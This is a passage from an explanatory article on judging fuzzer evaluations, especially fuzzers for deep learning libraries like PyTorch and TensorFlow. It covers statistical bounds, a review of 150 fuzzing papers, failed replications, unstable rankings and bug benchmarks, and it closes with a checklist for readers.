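How to interpret these rates depends on what counts as success. If a fuzzer succeeds whenever it finds more failures than random search, a useless fuzzer would succeed on about half of all targets by luck. Five successes on five targets would then be barely enough to rule out luck.

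The bounds are also valid only if the targets are drawn at random from those the claim covers. Researchers usually pick targets that are popular, open and easy to build, so the bounds provide little information about the rest.

Models from one family count for less because they tend to share weaknesses, so a fuzzer that succeeds on one will probably succeed on the others. A rough formula for the number of independent targets is

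n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the number of models, m is the number in each family, and r is the correlation between results within a family. Fourteen models in two families of seven, with r = 0.5, are worth about 3.5 independent ones. Success on all 14 then supports a rate of only 42%, not 81%. If models in a family always give the same result, the 14 are worth two, and the bound falls to 22%. Researchers rarely know r, so a cautious reader can simply count families. Two releases of PyTorch also share most of their code and should count as one family.

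### What a review of 150 evaluations found

Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 289 fuzzing papers that seven leading security and software engineering conferences published between 2018 and 2023, and read a random sample of 150 in detail. Most of the papers test conventional programs, but AI fuzzers need the same kinds of comparison.

| Fault | Papers out of 150 |
|---|---|
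| No measure of uncertainty, such as the spread between runs | 109 |
| No statistical test | 94 |
| Fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment | 83 |
| Unclear whether every fuzzer started from the same seeds | 45 |
| At least one relevant rival left out | 30 |
| Different seeds for different fuzzers | 8 |
| Unequal computing resources | 8 |
| No comparison with the tool that the new fuzzer builds on | 4 |

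Some of these choices can be legitimate. In three of the eight papers with different seeds, the fuzzers could not all use the same kind of input. Of the eight papers with unequal resources, one favoured the older tool, and four gave the new fuzzer time for preparation, such as analysing the program, on top of the fuzzing time every tool received.

The papers tested an average of 8.9 targets each. Even success on nine independent, held-out targets would only support a claim that the success rate is at least 72%. The papers are also hard to compare, because 576 of their 753 targets appear in only one paper.

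Too few runs can make a statistical test pointless. Schloegel and colleagues give an example in which one fuzzer covers 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 branches in three runs and another covers 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. The difference is obvious, but the most common test, the Mann–Whitney U test, uses only the order of the results. There are 20 ways to split six results into two groups of three, and in two of them one group lies entirely above the other. Chance alone would therefore produce such a complete separation 10% of the time, so the test can't reach the usual 5% significance level. With five runs each, the probability falls to 2 in 252, or 0.8%, but the test can still detect a difference only if the two groups hardly overlap. Twenty-two of the papers used this test with five runs or fewer.

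Counts of security flaws were unreliable too. The reviewers checked 339 CVE numbers from 35 papers. Developers had acknowledged 145 of the flaws and ignored 69. Another 37 were invalid, and the details of 88 were not yet public.

Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce results from eight papers, and could not fully support the claims they examined.

| Fuzzer | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
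| MemLock | On one program, it found the published crashes only with an artificially small memory limit that the paper did not mention. On three programs, it reported more "unique crashes" than the older fuzzer AFL but found three bugs to AFL's four. |
| SoFi | Developers had rejected all seven of the vulnerabilities it claimed in current browser engines. Part of the code was missing. |
| DARWIN | It had the highest coverage on four of 18 programs. The paper reported 15 of 19. |
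| FuzzJIT | It covered 2% to 12% less code than its rival Fuzzilli. The paper reported 16% to 33% more. |
| EcoFuzz | It found more "paths", a measure of its own choosing, but in most comparisons it covered fewer branches than its rivals. |
| PolyFuzz | In one released test, its seeds covered 814 connections in the code before any fuzzing, while a rival's seeds covered 218. Its developers said that the original experiments had used the same seeds for all tools. |
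| Firm-AFL | Missing instructions and files prevented a full test. The rival ran on an older version of AFL. |
| FishFuzz | On one program, its lead over AFL++ was 8.4% when measured with its own instrumented copy of the program and 1.7% with a standard copy. |

The DARWIN case shows why a random baseline should resemble the new fuzzer as closely as possible. DARWIN uses an evolutionary algorithm to decide how often to apply each mutation. The reviewers kept the rest of the fuzzer and replaced the algorithm with random choices that changed at regular intervals. They found no significant difference in coverage, so there was no evidence that the evolutionary algorithm helped. The replication of MDPFuzz reached a similar conclusion about that fuzzer's novelty measure.

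The counts from the random sample of 150 papers are better evidence of how common the faults are than the eight cases. The reviewers picked those eight papers because the evaluations had caught their attention, so the cases do not give an error rate for the field.

### Rankings that change with the program

Even a sound comparison of fuzzers can give a different winner on the next program. *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation* (Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2022) tested four conventional fuzzers on 11 programs, from image decoders to a database. Each fuzzer ran 24 times on each program, for 24 hours per run, and each run started from a different random selection of seeds.

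For every ten places higher a program ranked by size, libFuzzer fell about one rank among the four fuzzers and AFL++ rose about one. The rank of Entropic, a variant of libFuzzer, did not change significantly with any of the measured properties. FlashFuzz uses libFuzzer's engine, and PyTorch is far larger than these programs, so another engine might do better on PyTorch. Qin and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to replacing the engine in FlashFuzz.

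The origin of the seeds can reverse the ranking of fuzzers on a single program. On lcms, a colour-management library, Wolff and colleagues started all four fuzzers from seeds that libFuzzer had generated in earlier campaigns. AFL++ came first and libFuzzer last, and a random AFL run had an 85% chance of beating a random libFuzzer run. With seeds that AFL had generated, Entropic came first, AFL came last, and AFL's chance of beating libFuzzer fell below 1%. libFuzzer and AFL probably came last on their own seeds because they had already found most of what they could reach from them.

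The effect of a given property also varied between programs. Seeds with higher initial coverage improved AFL++'s rank relative to Entropic's on an image library but worsened it on a network library. A regression that allowed effects to differ between programs explained about 81% of the variation in rank, considerably more than one that used the same effects for every program. Correcting for program size and seeds with a single formula is therefore not enough to predict which fuzzer will do better on a new program.

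Wolff and colleagues measured coverage rather than bugs, and none of their programs was an AI system. But the results on PyTorch and TensorFlow suggest that rankings are no more stable on AI libraries and compilers, and there is no obvious reason why they would be.

Developers who repeatedly test a fuzzer on one benchmark also risk fitting it too closely to that benchmark's programs. Some fuzzing experts worried that this had happened to AFL++, because FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, ran more than 100 experiments on it in two years while AFL++'s developers were improving it. Schloegel and colleagues cite advice from 2022 to split the programs into one set for development and another for the final test, and to use at least ten programs with ten runs each.

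### Known bugs as a common test

Coverage is only a proxy for finding bugs, so a benchmark of real bugs is a more direct test. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers* collected 627 bugs that users had reported in PyTorch and TensorFlow between 2020 and 2022. It then ran three fuzzers on the releases that contained them. Only 257 of the bugs were in functions that at least one of the fuzzers could test, and the fuzzers missed 235 of those.

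| Fuzzer | PyTorch bugs found | TensorFlow bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| FreeFuzz | 8 of 176 | 2 of 43 |
| DeepREL | 7 of 176 | 1 of 43 |
| DocTer | 1 of 134 | 3 of 41 |

FreeFuzz ranked first on PyTorch, and DocTer ranked first on TensorFlow. The TensorFlow counts of three, two and one are too small to establish an order, but DocTer's drop to last place on PyTorch is harder to explain by chance.

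Even the PyTorch ranking depends on how one treats releases for which a tool produced no tests. DeepREL produced none for release 1.11, which contains 50 of the 176 bugs, and the benchmark counts these as misses. When releases for which a tool produced no tests are excluded, DeepREL found 5.6% of the bugs and FreeFuzz 4.8%, which puts DeepREL ahead. A tool that fails to run is a real problem for its user, but a table should report this separately from a search that finds nothing.

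The fuzzers missed some bugs because they didn't try extreme enough values. FreeFuzz and DeepREL, for example, never tried an integer above 1,024, while one TensorFlow crash requires a number in the quintillions. Adding a simple generator of extreme values helped the three fuzzers find 12, 12 and 14 more bugs. But the researchers designed the generator after studying the missed bugs, so only a fresh set of bugs could show how well it generalises.

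*BugsInDLLs* (Naziri, Singh and colleagues, 2025) provides a newer set of reproducible bugs, with 46 in JAX, 37 in PyTorch and 29 in TensorFlow. Each comes with a script that recreates the software environment it needs, since some GPU bugs appear only with particular drivers. The database could make comparisons between fuzzers much fairer, but so far it has mostly been used to demonstrate how to run such a comparison. In a demonstration on a single PyTorch release, FreeFuzz reproduced neither of two bugs and could not test one of the two functions at all.

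The selection favours bugs that are easy to reproduce. Naziri and colleagues started with 1,053 closed reports and kept 112 bugs that developers had fixed and the team could reproduce. All the reports are public and date from 2024 or earlier, so a recent language model may have been trained on them, which could give a fuzzer that uses it an unfair advantage. For such a fuzzer, a held-out bug should be one that became public after the model's training cutoff.

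The number of bugs found also does not show how important they are. Mu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation*, sorted 3,000 reports that developers of PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore had marked as high priority into 21 kinds. Fuzzers that test a framework by altering whole models could find eight of these kinds and were weakest on performance problems during training. The fuzzers also reported many duplicate crashes, and many of the altered models failed because they were invalid, not because the framework was faulty. A benchmark consisting mainly of crashes would not reveal most of these gaps.

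### How comparisons get narrowed

Two fuzzers can be compared only on functions that both support. For each fuzzer that Qin and colleagues compared with FlashFuzz, the table shows how many functions it supported out of those with a working FlashFuzz harness.

| Rival | Shared PyTorch functions | Shared TensorFlow functions |
|---|---|---|
| ACETest | 284 (25%) | 519 (78%) |
| Pathfinder | 529 (46%) | 478 (72%) |
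| TitanFuzz | 469 (41%) | 643 (97%) |

FlashFuzz's lead over ACETest on PyTorch therefore applies to a quarter of the functions that FlashFuzz supports. Comparing the tools only on shared functions is fair to both, but it doesn't show which would find more in the whole library. It also means we can't rank the three other tools, because each was compared with FlashFuzz on a different set of functions. A second comparison could run each tool on every function it supports and count zero for the functions it doesn't.

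Some fuzzers are left out of comparisons, so the winner is only the best of the tools that are open, complete and still running. Both Qin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues left out FuzzGPT because its code is not public. Zhang and colleagues also left out FUTURE, which has no adapter for PyTorch, and IvySyn, which depends on software that is no longer available. They could run FreeFuzz and DeepREL, but could not extend them to some functions because the published code lacks the parts that extract constraints and match functions.

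A fair comparison with an older fuzzer may also require giving it a newer language model. TitanFuzz originally used a model from 2022. After consulting TitanFuzz's developers, Qin and colleagues replaced that model with the newer and larger Qwen2.5-Coder, which has 7 billion parameters, and confirmed that this improved TitanFuzz's coverage, validity and bug finding. Without the change, FlashFuzz's lead over TitanFuzz would partly have reflected three years of progress in language models.

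Some of that advantage may remain, because FlashFuzz's harnesses came from Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model. Using the same model for both tools would help separate the effect of the design from that of the model, although their costs would still differ because TitanFuzz needs its model for every test. The ten-minute budget per function also appears to cover only the fuzzing, not the time Claude took to write the harnesses.

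Some researchers compare their tool with rivals they haven't run. *Your Fix Is My Exploit* (2025) presents DFuzz, which found 27 bugs in TensorFlow. Sixteen of them already existed in an older release that TitanFuzz and FuzzGPT had tested. The paper concludes that those fuzzers had missed them, since developers would otherwise have fixed the bugs. That assumption is weak, because developers had fixed only four of the 27 bugs that DFuzz reported. The comparison also can't reveal bugs that the rivals found and DFuzz missed.

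The same work provides good evidence that unusual test values from one library are useful in another. DFuzz took its values from PyTorch, yet found 27 bugs in TensorFlow and only ten in PyTorch. The difference does not show that the values work better in TensorFlow, because PyTorch may have had fewer bugs left after heavy testing by other fuzzers, which is the explanation favoured in the paper. A random baseline on each library would separate the quality of the values from the number of bugs that remain.

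### A checklist for judging a paper's claim

| Look for | If it is missing |
|---|---|
| A statement of what carries over: the search, the saved tests or the lead over rivals | Work out which of the three the experiment measured, and discount the other two |
| Separate lists of tuning targets and held-out targets | Assume that every target influenced the design |
| Held-out targets from several families | Count each family once and apply 0.05^(1/n) if all succeeded |
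| A result for every target, including those on which a tool would not run | Distrust the average |
| Equal time, hardware and seeds, with setup and porting costs | Add the likely setup cost and see whether the lead survives |
| Random search with the same validity checks and oracle | Treat the gain as unknown |
| A version with the new component removed or replaced by random choices | Credit the whole tool, not the new idea |
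| At least ten runs, with their spread | Ignore small differences |
| Failures grouped by cause and confirmed by developers or an independent check | Ignore the number of crashes, alarms or CVEs |
| Validity ratios and false-alarm rates for each target | Consider whether the oracle or the harness produced the difference |
| Current versions of the rivals, comparable language models and reasons for leaving tools out | Read "best" as "best of the tools that ran" |
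| The share of each tool's functions that the comparison covers | Apply the result only to the shared functions |
| Public code, seeds and raw results | Run a small trial on the new target before relying on the claim |
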